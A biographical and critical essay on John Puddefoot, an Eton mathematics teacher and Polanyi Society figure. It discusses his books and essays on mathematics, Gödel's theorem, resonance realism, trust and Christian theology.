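# John Puddefoot: Eton mathematics teacher and writer on science, theology and the mind

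## Puddefoot's career at Eton and his place among writers on science and theology

John C. Puddefoot taught at Eton College, the English boarding school near Windsor, and wrote on mathematics, Christian theology and the philosophy of mind. His two books are *Logic and Affirmation* (1987), on mathematics and theology, and *God and the Mind Machine* (1996), on computers, artificial intelligence and the soul. Between 1983 and 2008 he also wrote essays and reviews for the periodical of the Polanyi Society, a small association of scholars who study the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

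Few schoolteachers write books on computers and the soul, and Puddefoot's approach was also unusual because he began with mathematical proof, the kind of reasoning a machine seems most able to do unaided. He took from Polanyi the view that all knowledge involves a person who accepts it and takes responsibility for accepting it. Anyone who holds that view about proofs must eventually ask what to make of a computer that produces one.

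### Eton and the Polanyi Society

Most of the firm dates in Puddefoot's career come from the Polanyi Society's periodical, *Tradition & Discovery*. *Tradition & Discovery* (1991), in an issue with a preface dated May of that year, lists him as the Society's coordinator for the United Kingdom, but it is not clear when he took on the job. He still held it according to the Polanyi Society (1997) and *Tradition & Discovery* (2000). By the next volume, *Tradition & Discovery* (2001), he had become one of two representatives at large, alongside Andy Sanders, a Dutch theologian who had written a book on Polanyi's theory of knowledge. The Polanyi Society (2003, 2005) lists him in the same role, and no end date has been found.

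These were volunteer posts in a modest organisation. Scholars founded the Polanyi Society in the early 1970s, and it held its annual meetings alongside those of the American Academy of Religion. British readers of Polanyi had their own review, *Convivium*, which had merged into the American periodical by 1991. In the 1991 issue, Richard Gelwick, the Society's general coordinator, described a very low budget, unpaid labour and long printing delays. A little over 130 people attended the Society's centennial conference at Kent State University in Ohio that spring, and Gelwick considered it an outstanding success.

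Puddefoot did more for the Society than have his name on the inside cover. *Comments on Michael Polanyi, Scientist and Philosopher*, by Wetherick, Gowenlock and colleagues, discusses the biography of Polanyi that William T. Scott began and the Jesuit scholar Martin Moleski finished. In it, Moleski recalls that Puddefoot corresponded in 1994 about the last chapter of Scott's draft and in 1999 sent "detailed and very helpful comments" on the first. Moleski also thought, but was not certain, that the two had met at Society meetings in the early 1990s. Puddefoot's own contribution to the discussion, the essay "What Is a Biography?", is much cooler about the finished book.

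The best evidence of Puddefoot's teaching is a contributor's note printed with his *Resonance Realism* in the 1993–94 volume. The editors wrote that he "teaches at Eton", coordinates the British Polanyi group, and is writing a book in which ideas from the article form a major part. They did not give the book's title, so it may or may not be the one that appeared in 1996. They also did not name the subject he taught. The description of him as a mathematics teacher fits well with the topic of his first book, but it still needs to be confirmed by the school. The Society's listings from 2001 to 2005 give a contact for him at Eton College, so his connection with the school lasted at least a dozen years.

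His degrees, the years he joined and left Eton, the posts he held there and any training he had in theology still need to be established. Eton's publications and the jackets of his two books are the obvious places to look.

### Church ties

The case for calling Puddefoot an Anglican rests on the publisher of his 1996 book, but an author need not belong to his publisher's church. The publisher was SPCK, the Society for Promoting Christian Knowledge, a Christian publisher and mission society that members of the Church of England founded in 1698. Its connection with the Church has lasted. *John Pritchard*, a short life from St John's College, Durham, lists the chairmanship of SPCK among the offices held by Pritchard, a former Bishop of Oxford. The same reasoning, applied to Puddefoot's first book, would make him a Presbyterian, since it came from an Edinburgh press and its editor was a minister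 of the Church of Scotland.

Puddefoot's own essays are better evidence, though they name no denomination. In *Resonance Realism* he writes as a Christian theologian addressing other Christians. He worries about what helps and harms "the evangelical mission of the Church", and he wants theologians to stop expecting newcomers to begin by believing that Jesus is God incarnate. He argues that this belief may come at the end of a long education, much as physics students come to understand the W and Z particles at the end of their training.

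Six years later, Puddefoot's tone had changed. In *The Trust Relationship*, a paper in the 1999–2000 volume, he blames the decline of Christianity largely on its failure to command trust. He has "the gravest doubts" about much of what mainstream religions require people to believe and do to be saved. He also writes that he tries to live by the Four Sublime States of Buddhism, which are loving-kindness, compassion, appreciative joy and equanimity, and that it makes no difference to him that they are Buddhist. Neither essay establishes whether he belonged to the Church of England or had left it, or whether he ever held a church office. Until someone checks Crockford's Clerical Directory, the register of Anglican clergy in Britain, calling him "Anglican" is a guess based on a publisher's name.

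### Michael Polanyi

Polanyi (1891–1976) came from a Jewish family in Budapest and qualified first as a doctor. He studied physical chemistry at Karlsruhe in 1913 and 1914, and Einstein approved some of his early work. He served as a medical officer in the Austro-Hungarian army for most of the First World War and returned to research as soon as he could. The historian Tibor Frank, writing for the Polanyi Society, traces his two emigrations, from Hungary to Germany at the end of 1919 and from Berlin to Manchester after Hitler came to power in 1933. Polanyi held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester until 1948, when he gave up chemistry for philosophy. His main philosophical book, *Personal Knowledge*, came out in 1958.

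Polanyi was a first-rate scientist, and his laboratory work shaped what he later wrote about knowledge. The psychologist N. E. Wetherick, writing in Wetherick and colleagues, recalls two of his ideas. One was a theory of how gases cling to solid surfaces. His contemporaries rejected it, and he was not free to teach it at Manchester, but it later turned out to be fundamentally right. The other was a new kind of physical force, which he proposed to explain some of his results. Advances in quantum theory showed that it did not exist. He had believed firmly in both ideas, and at the time he could not have used any rule of method to tell which would survive.

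Wetherick argues that a general law always claims more than the evidence has shown, because scientists cannot list every condition that might affect the result. If a chemist concludes that A is always followed by B, B may depend on a condition that was present in every trial so far and that nobody thought to mention. Another condition, which would have prevented B, may never have occurred. Research would stop if scientists refused to go beyond the evidence, so they commit themselves to the law while knowing that it may be false.

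Even an expert can be wrong when making this kind of commitment. Brian Gowenlock, who studied chemistry at Manchester during the war, remembers a lecturer saying in late July 1945 that Polanyi thought a uranium chain reaction could not make a bomb, because the heat would blow the material apart too soon. The lecturer began the next week's lecture by correcting this.

### Tacit knowing

Polanyi's favourite illustration of how people know things was a blind man's stick. Someone using one for the first time feels it knock against the palm. With practice, the user stops noticing the knocks and feels the kerb at the far end of the stick. The sensations in the palm are still there, but the user now relies on them to attend to the kerb.

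Polanyi called our awareness of the things we rely on *subsidiary*, and our awareness of what we attend to through them *focal*. We cannot be aware of the same sensation in both ways at once, so a walker who starts to study the pressure on his palm loses track of where the kerb is. He also could not write down which pressures mean kerb and which mean grass fully enough for a beginner to manage by reading the list. Polanyi used the term *tacit knowing* for grasping something by relying on clues, skills and bodily habits that we cannot fully state.

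Polanyi thought that science works in the same way. A student learns to read an X-ray plate or judge a doubtful result by working beside someone who already can, and picks up things that neither of them could put into a manual. In the 1991 issue of the Polanyi Society's periodical, the literature teacher M. Elizabeth Wallace sums up the argument of *Personal Knowledge* by saying that if scientists had really followed the strict, detached and impersonal rules people attribute to them, they would have destroyed science long ago. Polanyi therefore called the knower's own contribution "no mere imperfection but a vital component of his knowledge".

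Puddefoot extends the idea to a person's whole language, culture and history, which on his reading of Polanyi serve as one vast subsidiary. People perceive the world by relying on them and cannot set them aside. He criticises the example of the stick, however, because he thinks it encourages readers to suppose that the clues must have some essential connection with the thing they reveal. It may do so because the stick touches both the hand and the kerb and carries the jolt between them. The words of a physical theory do not touch an electron in that way, or resemble it. Puddefoot finds it remarkable that people learn to know the world through bodies, languages and theories that are quite unlike it.

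### Why theologians took up Polanyi

British theologians of the mid-twentieth century faced a challenge from logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement of fact means something only if observation could in principle verify it. By that test, most talk of God is meaningless. Polanyi, a distinguished chemist, gave them a reply. If scientists must commit themselves beyond their evidence, and rely on a tradition and training they cannot fully justify, then a believer who does the same is not being unusually irrational.

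Wetherick, who reads Polanyi as an atheist, thinks theologians took too much comfort from this. He argues that a scientist should be able to name the evidence that would persuade him to give up a theory, whereas theologians never can, although he admits that some scientists are no better. The objection has force because Polanyi's argument removes one reason for dismissing religious belief, that it involves commitment, but gives no reason to think any particular religious commitment is sound. In his reply in Wetherick and colleagues, Moleski says he disagrees about dogma and revealed truth but leaves the argument for another occasion.

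Lesslie Newbigin, a British bishop who had spent much of his career in India, applied Polanyi's ideas on a larger scale. Christianity Today's *A Word in Season* explains that Newbigin used them to attack the division between facts, which schools teach as public knowledge, and values, which they leave to private choice. If nobody can know anything without believing something, the division has no basis. Newbigin's book *The Other Side of 1984* gave rise to a newsletter and a programme called The Gospel and Our Culture, and he told the Polanyi Society that the whole programme owed a great deal to Polanyi. Puddefoot's first known publication was a review of the book, *Review of Lesslie Newbigin's The other side of '84* (1983).

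Thomas F. Torrance (1913–2007, according to the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery*, 2007) was the theologian who mattered most for Puddefoot. A Church of Scotland minister, he edited Puddefoot's first book and for many years taught Christian dogmatics, the systematic study of doctrine, at the University of Edinburgh. In *Theological Science* (1969) he argued that theology is a science, by which he meant an inquiry whose methods depend on the nature of its object. Physicists fit their methods to matter, and theologians should likewise fit theirs to God as he has made himself known. This view agreed well with Polanyi's picture of a scientist who responds to a reality he did not invent and relies on his own judgement at the risk of being wrong. Torrance knew Polanyi personally and wrote a memoir of him for the Society's periodical.

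The theologians took a theory of knowledge from Polanyi, and his own religion would have been harder to use. He had been received into the Roman Catholic Church, but by Wetherick's account he never attended a service afterwards. In the 1940s he went for a time to a Presbyterian church in the Manchester suburb of Didsbury, and in March 1948 he wrote to thank its minister for "a lasting influence in my life". Near the end of his life, Wetherick reports, he held that one should worship God in order to make God exist. Moleski believes that Polanyi was on the side of faith, but describes his religion as a Christianity without church, revelation, rituals or Christ.

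Puddefoot belonged to this circle but did not agree with everyone in it. He thought Torrance, who stressed that the world is simply given to us, gave too little weight to the language and history through which we come to know it. He disagreed more with Ian Barbour, Arthur Peacocke and John Polkinghorne, three scientists turned theologians who were then the best-known writers in English on science and religion. They called themselves critical realists, meaning that they believed scientific theories and religious doctrines both describe a real world, though imperfectly. Puddefoot objected that they kept asking how well a theory compares with reality, although nobody can make that comparison without relying on some theory.

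The Central and East European Society for Phenomenology's *John Puddefoot* includes a list of his articles that suggests how he came to Torrance's notice. The second-earliest, from 1984, has the same title as a book Torrance published that year, *Transformation and Convergence in the Frame of Knowledge*, and is presumably a review of it. Puddefoot's *Logic and Affirmation* appeared under Torrance's editorship in 1987. In 1988, the Polanyi Society's *Tradition and Discovery* published a review of it by Terence Kennedy, about thirteen pages long, and a short piece by Puddefoot titled "Beyond Polanyi" in the same issue.

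## Logic and Affirmation (1987): what mathematics and theology have in common

*Logic and Affirmation: Perspectives in Mathematics and Theology* is a 212-page book, which Scottish Academic Press in Edinburgh sold for £12.50. Puddefoot's book was the ninth in Theology and Science at the Frontiers of Knowledge, a series edited by Torrance that brought Christian theology into contact with the sciences. Torrance also wrote the volume's three-page *General Foreword* (1987). The publication was associated with two American bodies, the Center of Theological Inquiry, a research institute in Princeton, and the Templeton Foundation, which the investor John Templeton set up to fund work on science and religion.

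Torrance had known Puddefoot's work for some years. In 1980 he edited a collection on Polanyi that included Puddefoot's essay "Indwelling: Formal and Non-Formal Elements in Faith and Life", which Sinnett cites in *Another Mathematician's Apology* (1993). The essay is Puddefoot's earliest known publication, three years older than his review of Newbigin.

Sinnett also quotes a story from the book's opening pages. As an undergraduate at Oxford, Puddefoot met a student taking a joint degree in mathematics and philosophy who had decided to give up the philosophy because thinking too much about what he was doing had left him unable to do mathematics. The story illustrates tacit knowing. Like the walker who studies the pressure of the stick on his palm, the student had turned his attention to the things he needed to rely on.

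Puddefoot starts from Polanyi, and his title echoes "The Logic of Affirmation", the eighth chapter of Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge*. A chapter-by-chapter account of Puddefoot's argument would require the book itself or Terence Kennedy's long review of it.

### Affirmation, proof and opinion

An affirmation is a person's own act of accepting a claim as true, for which that person stays responsible. Polanyi compared a sentence that nobody asserts to an unsigned cheque, since the words may be in perfect order but nobody has yet committed to them.

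Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many prime numbers shows how affirmation differs from proof. If you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, the result must have a prime factor. That factor cannot be on the list, because dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. So no finite list contains every prime. A pupil can copy out this proof correctly without following it or caring whether the conclusion holds. A pupil who sees why the steps work and accepts the conclusion has affirmed it.

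Another pupil might believe the same conclusion because it sounds likely, which is bare opinion even though the conclusion is right. Polanyi thought that someone who affirms a claim submits to standards he did not invent and holds that other people ought to accept the claim too. He called this *universal intent*. In *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Gulick describes commitment as having a personal pole and a universal one. An opinion offered as a matter of taste has only the personal pole.

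### Polanyi on mathematics

Polanyi argued that even mathematics, the likeliest candidate for knowledge without a knower, depends on people. In a formal system, meaning a set of symbols with fixed rules for handling them, somebody has to understand the undefined terms, accept the axioms, and recognise a correct series of moves as a proof of something. The rules also don't separate deep theorems from the endless supply of true but worthless ones. Mathematicians have to judge which results are interesting, and Polanyi thought no account of what mathematics is could leave out that judgement.

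Puddefoot defined reality as whatever we expect to show itself in the future in ways we cannot yet specify. Mathematics meets that definition without experiments, so he did not conclude that mathematicians make things up as they please. For example, sixteenth-century algebraists introduced square roots of negative numbers as a device for solving cubic equations. By the early nineteenth century, mathematicians had proved that, with these numbers, every polynomial equation in one unknown has a solution, which nobody had planned when the numbers were introduced.

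Prosch (1982), in *Polanyi's View of Religion in Personal Knowledge*, collects the passages in which Polanyi separates mathematics from natural science. Practitioners of both have a sense of touching something real. In science that sense is a sign that later observation will bring confirmation, while in mathematics it is a sign of further growth "within mathematics itself". Polanyi therefore spoke of the *verification* of a scientific theory by experience and the *validation* of a mathematical one. People accept a mathematical theory because it satisfies the standards of their discipline and gives the mind somewhere worth living. Mathematics may take its themes from experience, as geometry did from measuring land, but it does not need experience to confirm it.

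Some mathematical objects may correspond to nothing outside mathematics. Polanyi's example was aleph-three, a name for one of the larger sizes of infinite set. He thought such terms might be "altogether empty categories, well-defined, but applying to nothing".

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published a result that seems well suited to Polanyi's purposes. His first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system S that contains basic arithmetic, has axioms and rules that a mechanical procedure could check, and is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive both a statement and its denial from it. The argument has four steps.

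1. Give every formula in S, and every chain of formulas, its own code number. Whether a given chain proves a given formula then becomes a question about two numbers, and a calculation can settle it.
2. Use the code to build a formula, G, that is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G in S.
3. Suppose there were a proof of G in S. Some number would code it, and a calculation inside S would confirm this, which would amount to a proof that G is false. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G.
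4. The absence of such a proof is exactly what G means. So if S is consistent, G is true.

With a slightly stronger assumption, Gödel showed that S contains no disproof of G either.

Polanyi was most interested in the fourth step. A mathematician who has followed the argument accepts G by thinking about what it means, although G cannot be derived in S. He can then add G to the axioms. The enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own, so he can repeat this without end. Polanyi regarded each addition as a small discovery, an act of understanding that the old rules did not dictate and for which the mathematician is personally responsible.

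There are two objections to this argument. The first is that it shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent. The standard systems of arithmetic can prove that conditional themselves, but they cannot prove their own consistency. So the mathematician can go further than S and conclude that G is true only by believing that S is consistent, and for a long and unfamiliar set of axioms he may have no good grounds for believing it.

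The second is that G lacks a proof only in S. If we add to S the axiom that S is consistent, G follows by ordinary steps. The theorem does not produce a truth that no system can prove, so a critic can say that the mathematician has just moved to a stronger system and proved G there.

Polanyi can fairly reply that somebody must accept the stronger system too, since nobody can go on proving each system in another one for ever. But Euclid's readers already had to accept his axioms before they could prove anything, so Gödel's theorem illustrates Polanyi's point about affirmation more than it establishes it. The theorem does show that people who accept a set of axioms as true of the ordinary numbers have committed themselves to more than they can derive from those axioms. True axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, so anyone who accepts them as true must also accept that they are consistent, and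 must therefore accept G.

This conclusion is much smaller than the one religious writers sometimes draw. *The God of the Mathematicians*, in First Things, says that Gödel's theorems imply machines will never think, and reports that Gödel took this to mean that no credible account of reality can leave out God. The four steps above contain nothing about God, and they cannot even show that arithmetic is consistent, which almost every mathematician believes.

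### Gelwick and Prosch on whether God is discovered

Polanyi grouped religion with mathematics and the arts. In his account, believers take ordinary experience as their raw material, live within a framework of worship and doctrine, and accept it because of what they find there. The grouping is attractive to a theologian because nobody thinks less of a theorem for lacking experimental confirmation. It is also risky, because a mathematical concept such as the infinite number aleph-three may apply to nothing, and the same might be true of a religious doctrine.

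Richard Gelwick and Harry Prosch argued over this risk for several years. Gelwick, the Polanyi Society's general coordinator, had written in *The Way of Discovery* (1977) that scientists and theologians explore different levels of one reality. Prosch, an American philosopher who had written *Meaning* (1975) with Polanyi, attacked the claim in a review. They presented opposing papers at a meeting in Dallas in November 1980, and the journal *Zygon* printed both in 1982.

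Prosch understood Polanyi to think that scientists find what was there before them, whereas the realities of art and religion exist only within the systems that people build and maintain. He relied on Polanyi's statement that God exists in the sense that people are to worship and obey him, and "not as a fact". He also cited Polanyi's view that the Genesis creation story, despite the evidence that its events did not happen, is a far more intelligent account of the world than one that describes it as a chance collection of atoms. Prosch argued that a claim that can survive such evidence is not a report of events. He added that he had tried several times to persuade Polanyi that a living religion must believe in its own supernatural origin, and had failed.

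Gelwick (1982), in *Science and Reality, Religion and God*, replied that this would leave Polanyi restoring faith to all knowledge only so that people could believe in a God they had imagined. His best evidence is a sentence from the passage Prosch used, in which Polanyi wrote that verification and validation alike "claim the presence of something real and external to the speaker". Gelwick concluded that the two differ only in how much of the person they involve. He also accused Prosch of treating observation as the test of what is real, a view Polanyi had spent his later career attacking. Polanyi had written that minds and problems are more real than cobblestones because they have more power to surprise us.

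Polanyi's sentence about something external is weaker support than it looks. In a reply to Apczynski, in *Torrance on Polanyi and Polanyi on God*, Colin Weightman, a parish minister with a background in pure mathematics, points out that Polanyi was writing there about mathematics as well as religion. If aleph-three can be "external to the speaker", the phrase need only mean that a thing has a character of its own, which the speaker's wishes cannot change. Weightman believes that God created the world, and says he looked for that belief in Polanyi and did not find it. Apczynski answers that a God who gives the whole universe its meaning could not be one more external object, so Polanyi's refusal to call God a fact does not show that he thought God imaginary.

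The biographical evidence is no more decisive. Prosch quotes a 1948 letter in which Polanyi wrote that he felt he had "no right to describe myself as a Christian". Gelwick replies that the letter concerned a discussion of Marxism, and that Polanyi, a firm anti-Marxist, was doubting whether he could be a Christian if Christians had to sympathise with it. Even *Meaning* is poor evidence, because when Gelwick quoted it against Prosch, Prosch answered that he had written most of those passages himself. Clark, in *Polanyi on Religion*, compared the book with the lecture behind its chapter on accepting religion, and found only six paragraphs there that deal directly with religion. Clark concludes that nearly everything Polanyi wrote on religion fits either reading, and that his texts cannot settle the matter.

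Prosch seems to have the stronger argument about mathematics in *Personal Knowledge*, but "work of imagination" is a misleading name for what he describes. Once people have defined the counting numbers, they cannot choose how many primes there are. A God who resembled a mathematical reality would likewise be independent of any one believer's wishes. He would still not be what most Christians mean by God, because a truth that holds only within a system did not create the people who devised the system.

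Comparing religion with mathematics also hides a difference in how each handles disagreement. Geometers can study both Euclid's geometry and one that denies his parallel postulate, because each theorem holds only relative to its axioms. A Christian who says that God became man means that it happened and that those who deny it are mistaken, not that it follows within Christianity. Theologians can avoid the difficulty by limiting the comparison to how people come to know things. Mathematicians and believers may both have to accept a starting point, learn by practice and take responsibility for what they affirm, but this does not imply that numbers and God exist in the same way.

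### Later readers

Kennedy had already taken a side in the dispute about Polanyi's religion when he wrote *A review of John C. Puddefoot's logic and affirmation* (1988). In a 1979 book, which Prosch quotes with approval, he wrote that Polanyi lacked religious faith as Christian theologians understand it, and that Torrance was right to adjust Polanyi's theory of religion. *Book Review* (1989), in the British journal *Theology*, covered both *Logic and Affirmation* and Victor Fiddes's *Science and the Gospel*. Iain Paul published a three-page review of Puddefoot's book in the *Scottish Journal of Theology* in 1990.

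Sinnett cites the book three times in an article on the role of proof in mathematics, also in the *Scottish Journal of Theology*, and recommends it as a "helpful comparison of mathematics and theology", though from a slightly different point of view. The book does not seem to have reached everyone who might have wanted it. Weightman did not mention Puddefoot in his reply to Apczynski, a decade after the book came out. He wrote there that most commentators had missed how much mathematics mattered to Polanyi, and proposed to go through Polanyi's remarks on the subject himself if his parish left him time.

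## Resonance and trust: how Puddefoot thought we know what is real

A mathematician can accept a theorem without asking whether anything outside mathematics matches it, but claims about electrons or God seem to need more. The usual view, the *correspondence theory of truth*, is that a statement is true when it matches the way the world is. In *Resonance Realism* (1993–94), Puddefoot rejected that theory and proposed another way to tell when people are in touch with reality. He thought Polanyi's writings pointed towards it, but did not claim that Polanyi had worked it out. In his view, Polanyi took the reality of the world so much for granted that it mostly stayed in the background of his writings.

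### Comparing a theory with the world

Puddefoot's case against correspondence has four steps.

1. People know the world only by means of language, theory, history and culture, all of which they have made, and through bodies that have a history of their own.
2. To check whether a theory matches the world, someone would have to look at the world without relying on any of these and then set the theory beside it.
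3. Nobody can do that. Even a reading on an instrument becomes a fact only when someone interprets it in the light of a theory.
4. So matching the world cannot be the test by which anyone decides what to believe.

He went further and called correspondence "completely unintelligible". He argued that a realist who wants knowledge free of every human viewpoint must suppose that we can describe a thing as it is when nobody is describing it, or know it as it is when nobody knows it. He accepted that there is a world beyond our descriptions but doubted that it comes already divided into things. He liked the philosopher Rom Harré's word for this world, "glub".

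The four steps support their conclusion well, but they concern how people test a statement, and a statement might match the world even if nobody could check it. The further argument depends on an ambiguity. Someone in London can say that a lamp is burning in an empty house in Leeds, and the lamp burns whether or not anyone mentions it. This would be a contradiction only if the speaker had to describe the lamp and leave it undescribed at the same time, which no realist requires. Puddefoot could answer that "lamp" and "burning" are human ways of dividing up the glub. They are, but once people have agreed on what the words mean, their agreement does not determine whether the lamp is burning.

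### The tuning fork

If you hold a ringing tuning fork against a piano with the pedal down, the string of the same pitch starts to hum and most of the others stay quiet. Puddefoot thought theories and languages work like the fork. A fork can set something ringing even though, as he says, "it bears no essential resemblance to it", and the response still tells us something about the world. Scientists adjust a theory as a musician adjusts an instrument, listening for a louder and clearer echo. He meant this to cover ordinary life as well, including how people find their way round their own houses.

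Puddefoot knew that this could look like a covert way of comparing theories with reality. He answered that people compare one resonance with another, never a theory with the bare world, and that they can feel a resonance only while relying on the theory. He thought the better resonances were those that reverberate most in our lives, where echoes from outside match echoes in ourselves. By "ourselves" he meant people whom a culture has formed. A physicist trusts a theory partly because an experiment came out as expected, and partly because the result makes sense within the training, standards and hopes that physicists share. Speakers test a word in much the same way, by using it and noticing how others respond. Nothing in the world shows people which way to go next, but some theories get more response than others. People with a good "nose" pursue those theories, though they sometimes have to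 retrace their steps.

The image of resonance allows more correspondence between theory and world than Puddefoot wanted. A tuning fork and a string may look nothing alike, but they ring together because they share a natural frequency, and a piano tuner can measure both. Puddefoot could fairly reply that nobody can measure the world separately in this way. Even so, the fork and string match in one respect, if not in general, and many realists ask for no more than that between a theory and the world.

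### Torrance, Rorty, Goodman and the critical realists

Puddefoot agreed with Torrance that the world is *given*, but denied that our knowledge of it is given too. If people needed a correct language before they could know anything, they could never start. In practice, they often reach a new insight in clumsy terms and improve the terms afterwards. He thought Torrance distrusted all talk of construction as a betrayal of reality, though he admitted in an endnote that Torrance shows more awareness of the difficulty in other passages.

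Puddefoot thought the betrayal Torrance feared could be found in the work of Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who wanted to give up the idea that our statements must be judged against reality and aimed instead to keep an interesting conversation going. Puddefoot replied that a conversation with no new information from outside will run down into sameness, as a closed system does in thermodynamics, a comparison he drew from his own essay "Information and Creation". He added that "Rorty does not know what talking is about", since people judge even idle talk by what it does for the rest of their lives. The second objection is better, because Rorty accepted that the world causes people to form beliefs and denied only that it can justify them, so his conversation was not closed in the way the comparison requires.

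Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, came closest to Puddefoot's view. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978) he argued that people know the world only through *versions* of it, such as a physical theory or a painting, and that a version is right when it fits. Puddefoot agreed with nearly all of this. He objected to a passage near the end of the book in which Goodman tells readers to test a picture or statement by examining it along with what it refers to, because that sounds like the comparison Goodman had ruled out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had a similar worry and asked Goodman to explain what makes one version better than another by our own standards. Puddefoot's answer was resonance. But Putnam also offered a likely defence of Goodman, that his tests take place among versions too. On that reading "fit" and "resonance" are similar, though Puddefoot adds that something comes back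 to the person doing the testing.

Puddefoot had less to say about Barbour, Peacocke and Polkinghorne. His only support for the complaint that they compare theories with reality is an endnote that names one book by each and quotes none of them. Critical realists can also reply that a theory which keeps succeeding in new and unexpected cases is probably right, at least roughly, about what the world contains. His four steps do not address this argument, which is an inference from the theory's success and does not require anyone to look at the world from outside.

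### Learning to believe in Christ

Some theologians call the Incarnation, the doctrine that God became human in Jesus, *self-authenticating*, meaning that it carries its own proof. Puddefoot thought this did practical harm because it leads people to expect belief to come without work. Someone who has no idea what it would mean for Jesus to be Lord cannot notice any reason to think he is. The possibility first has to take shape in the person's mind. The person then learns more about it, tests it, feels whatever resonance it has, and may finally affirm it by personal judgement. Puddefoot's comparison with physics students and the W and Z particles rests on this reasoning.

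The task of theologians, he wrote, is therefore to create an intellectual environment in which people will pay attention to Jesus within a community of faith and find him persuasive, rather than to argue them into the belief. He thought religious teaching also gives people more room for their beliefs to resonate, and that those who lose it lose some of the depth of their lives. He put the Lordship of Jesus in the same category as a scientific theory or the remark that there is a waste-paper bin in the corner because, although they differ in importance, somebody has to judge each of them true.

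The parallel with physics works as advice about teaching but is weaker as a defence of the belief. A student who finishes a physics course can look at collisions that would have had different results if there were no W particle. Puddefoot does not say what someone would find through a long Christian education if Jesus were not the Word of God.

His theory also changed his account of the Incarnation. If "the unconceptualised world" means anything, he wrote, it means the world as God knows it, which no human can share. In becoming human, God came to know the world in a new way, through a body, a language and a culture. Jesus learned everything as other people learn it. Puddefoot thought this meant there was no need to say, as *kenotic* theologians do, that God emptied himself of knowledge to become human. It also ruled out *docetism*, the ancient view that Jesus only seemed to be a man. He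 thought it also explained why the fourth-century bishop Athanasius wrote that the Word took a body so that he could feel pain and know death.

This proposal explains what God gained better than it explains what Jesus lacked. In Mark's Gospel Jesus says that he does not know the day or the hour of the end, and kenotic theories are meant to account for such ignorance. The proposal also weakens the case against correspondence. If God knows the world as it is, there is a way the world is, and a human statement can agree with it or not, even if no human can check. Puddefoot could avoid this by holding that God's knowledge is too unlike ours for any statement to agree with it, but then Christian doctrines could not agree with it either.

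### Trust in place of truth

In *The Trust Relationship* (1999–2000), Puddefoot set out to replace the vocabulary of knowledge, reality and truth with one of trust, resonance and the worthwhile. His reasons were largely political. He argued that people who call their view "The Truth" claim more authority for it than they and their society can give it, and can then treat anyone who disagrees as a fool or a liar. He compared this with Karl Marx's idea of alienation, in which people end up serving things they have made. He used the term *metaphysical realism* for the belief that we can know or say how the world is apart from anyone's way of knowing it, and called this belief "foot-stamping totalitarianism in disguise".

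Puddefoot kept the word "true", but only as a label for things people can rely on. For him, to say it is true that a keyboard will type a paper is to say that people like us would advise you to rely on it, if typing a paper seems worth doing. He read "Jesus Christ rose from the dead" in the same way, as advice for someone choosing a person to devote their life to. In an endnote he invites readers to try the method on other statements, including that two to the eighth power is 256. That example counts against his account. Relying on the statement is good advice because doubling one eight times gives 256, whatever anyone advises. The statement's truth seems to explain why the advice is good, so being true cannot just mean being good advice.

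His points about trust do not depend on that definition. Hardly anyone can check most of what they know. Puddefoot had no first-hand experience of the experiments that support the existence of quarks, but he believed in them because he trusted particle physicists. He did not trust research on smoking that tobacco companies had paid for. He wrote that trust, like money, loses its value if enough people counterfeit it.

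He applied the same standard to religion. A sacred text can be no more trustworthy than the people who wrote it and the tradition that passed it on, so those who call it free of error are asking for more trust than any human work can deserve. Believers who quote the Bible to show that their view is God's still have to show why the Bible should be trusted. He thought the churches had squandered the trust of the people whose spiritual health they were supposed to look after, and that such trust was almost impossible to restore. He suspected that other religions looked more trustworthy partly because people knew less about them.

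Buddhism appealed to him for its practice. He thought it irrelevant, or even mischievous, to ask whether the Buddha's teachings are true in some deeper sense, and he said the same about the teachings of Jesus. What mattered to him was whether people find them worthwhile and let them change their lives. He also saw a link between resonance and the Buddhist pursuit of trust and equanimity, because a mind disturbed by mistrust is like air too noisy for anyone to hear an echo. He was not a convert, and he found many other teachings of Buddhism, along with those of Hinduism and Islam, interesting but did not feel moved to take them very seriously.

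When he wrote this, Puddefoot was an Anglican clergyman with three daughters and Head of Mathematics at Eton, according to the issue's notes on contributors, which follow Sanders's *Science, Religion and Polanyi's Comprehensive Realism*. His own essays don't specify his denomination or the subject he taught. The notes add that he criticised people who turned the study of Polanyi into a historical exercise, and thought the only worthy way to follow Polanyi was to take his ideas further. The title of his short piece "Beyond Polanyi" fits that aim.

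In both essays, Puddefoot accepts that there would still be a world without people, and denies that every view is as good as every other. But in the earlier essay the echo comes from the world, and the task of theologians is to help people see the importance of Jesus. In the later one he writes that "What we treat as reality is entirely a product of trust", and he treats the truth of what Jesus taught as beside the point. Many Christians could accept the earlier essay as a theory of how people learn, but to accept the later one they would have to give up something that Paul thought essential when he told the Corinthians that their faith was empty if Christ had not been raised.

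### Can a false creed resonate?

If the better view is the one that reverberates most in people's lives, a fanatical creed may rank highly, and its followers may trust one another completely. The standard example among readers of Polanyi is the Azande of central Africa, who blamed misfortunes on witches and used a poison oracle to identify them. When the oracle failed, they had further magical explanations. Their beliefs supported one another and made sense of daily life.

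Gulick had raised a version of this problem in *The Meaningful and the Real in Polanyian Perspective* (1999), where he asked how anyone can tell contact with reality from illusion or daydreaming. According to Phil Mullins in *The Real As Meaningful*, Gulick wrote partly in response to *Resonance Realism*, because he thought Puddefoot and Mullins had both merged what is real with what is meaningful. Mullins edited the Polanyi Society's periodical, which gave most of an issue in 1999–2000 to seven papers on the question, including *The Trust Relationship*.

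Puddefoot conceded that all our trust might be misplaced. He wrote that the Azande were neither irrational nor incoherent, but that Polanyi still thought them profoundly wrong. He denied that realists are any safer, since they have to trust whatever method they use to find out what is real. But people can choose carefully whom to trust. A community deserves trust when the way it works and corrects itself persuades us that it is not systematically deceiving itself, and when we can share its aims. It also needs dissenters. He wrote that people have a duty to say when their culture is wrong because they owe it so much.

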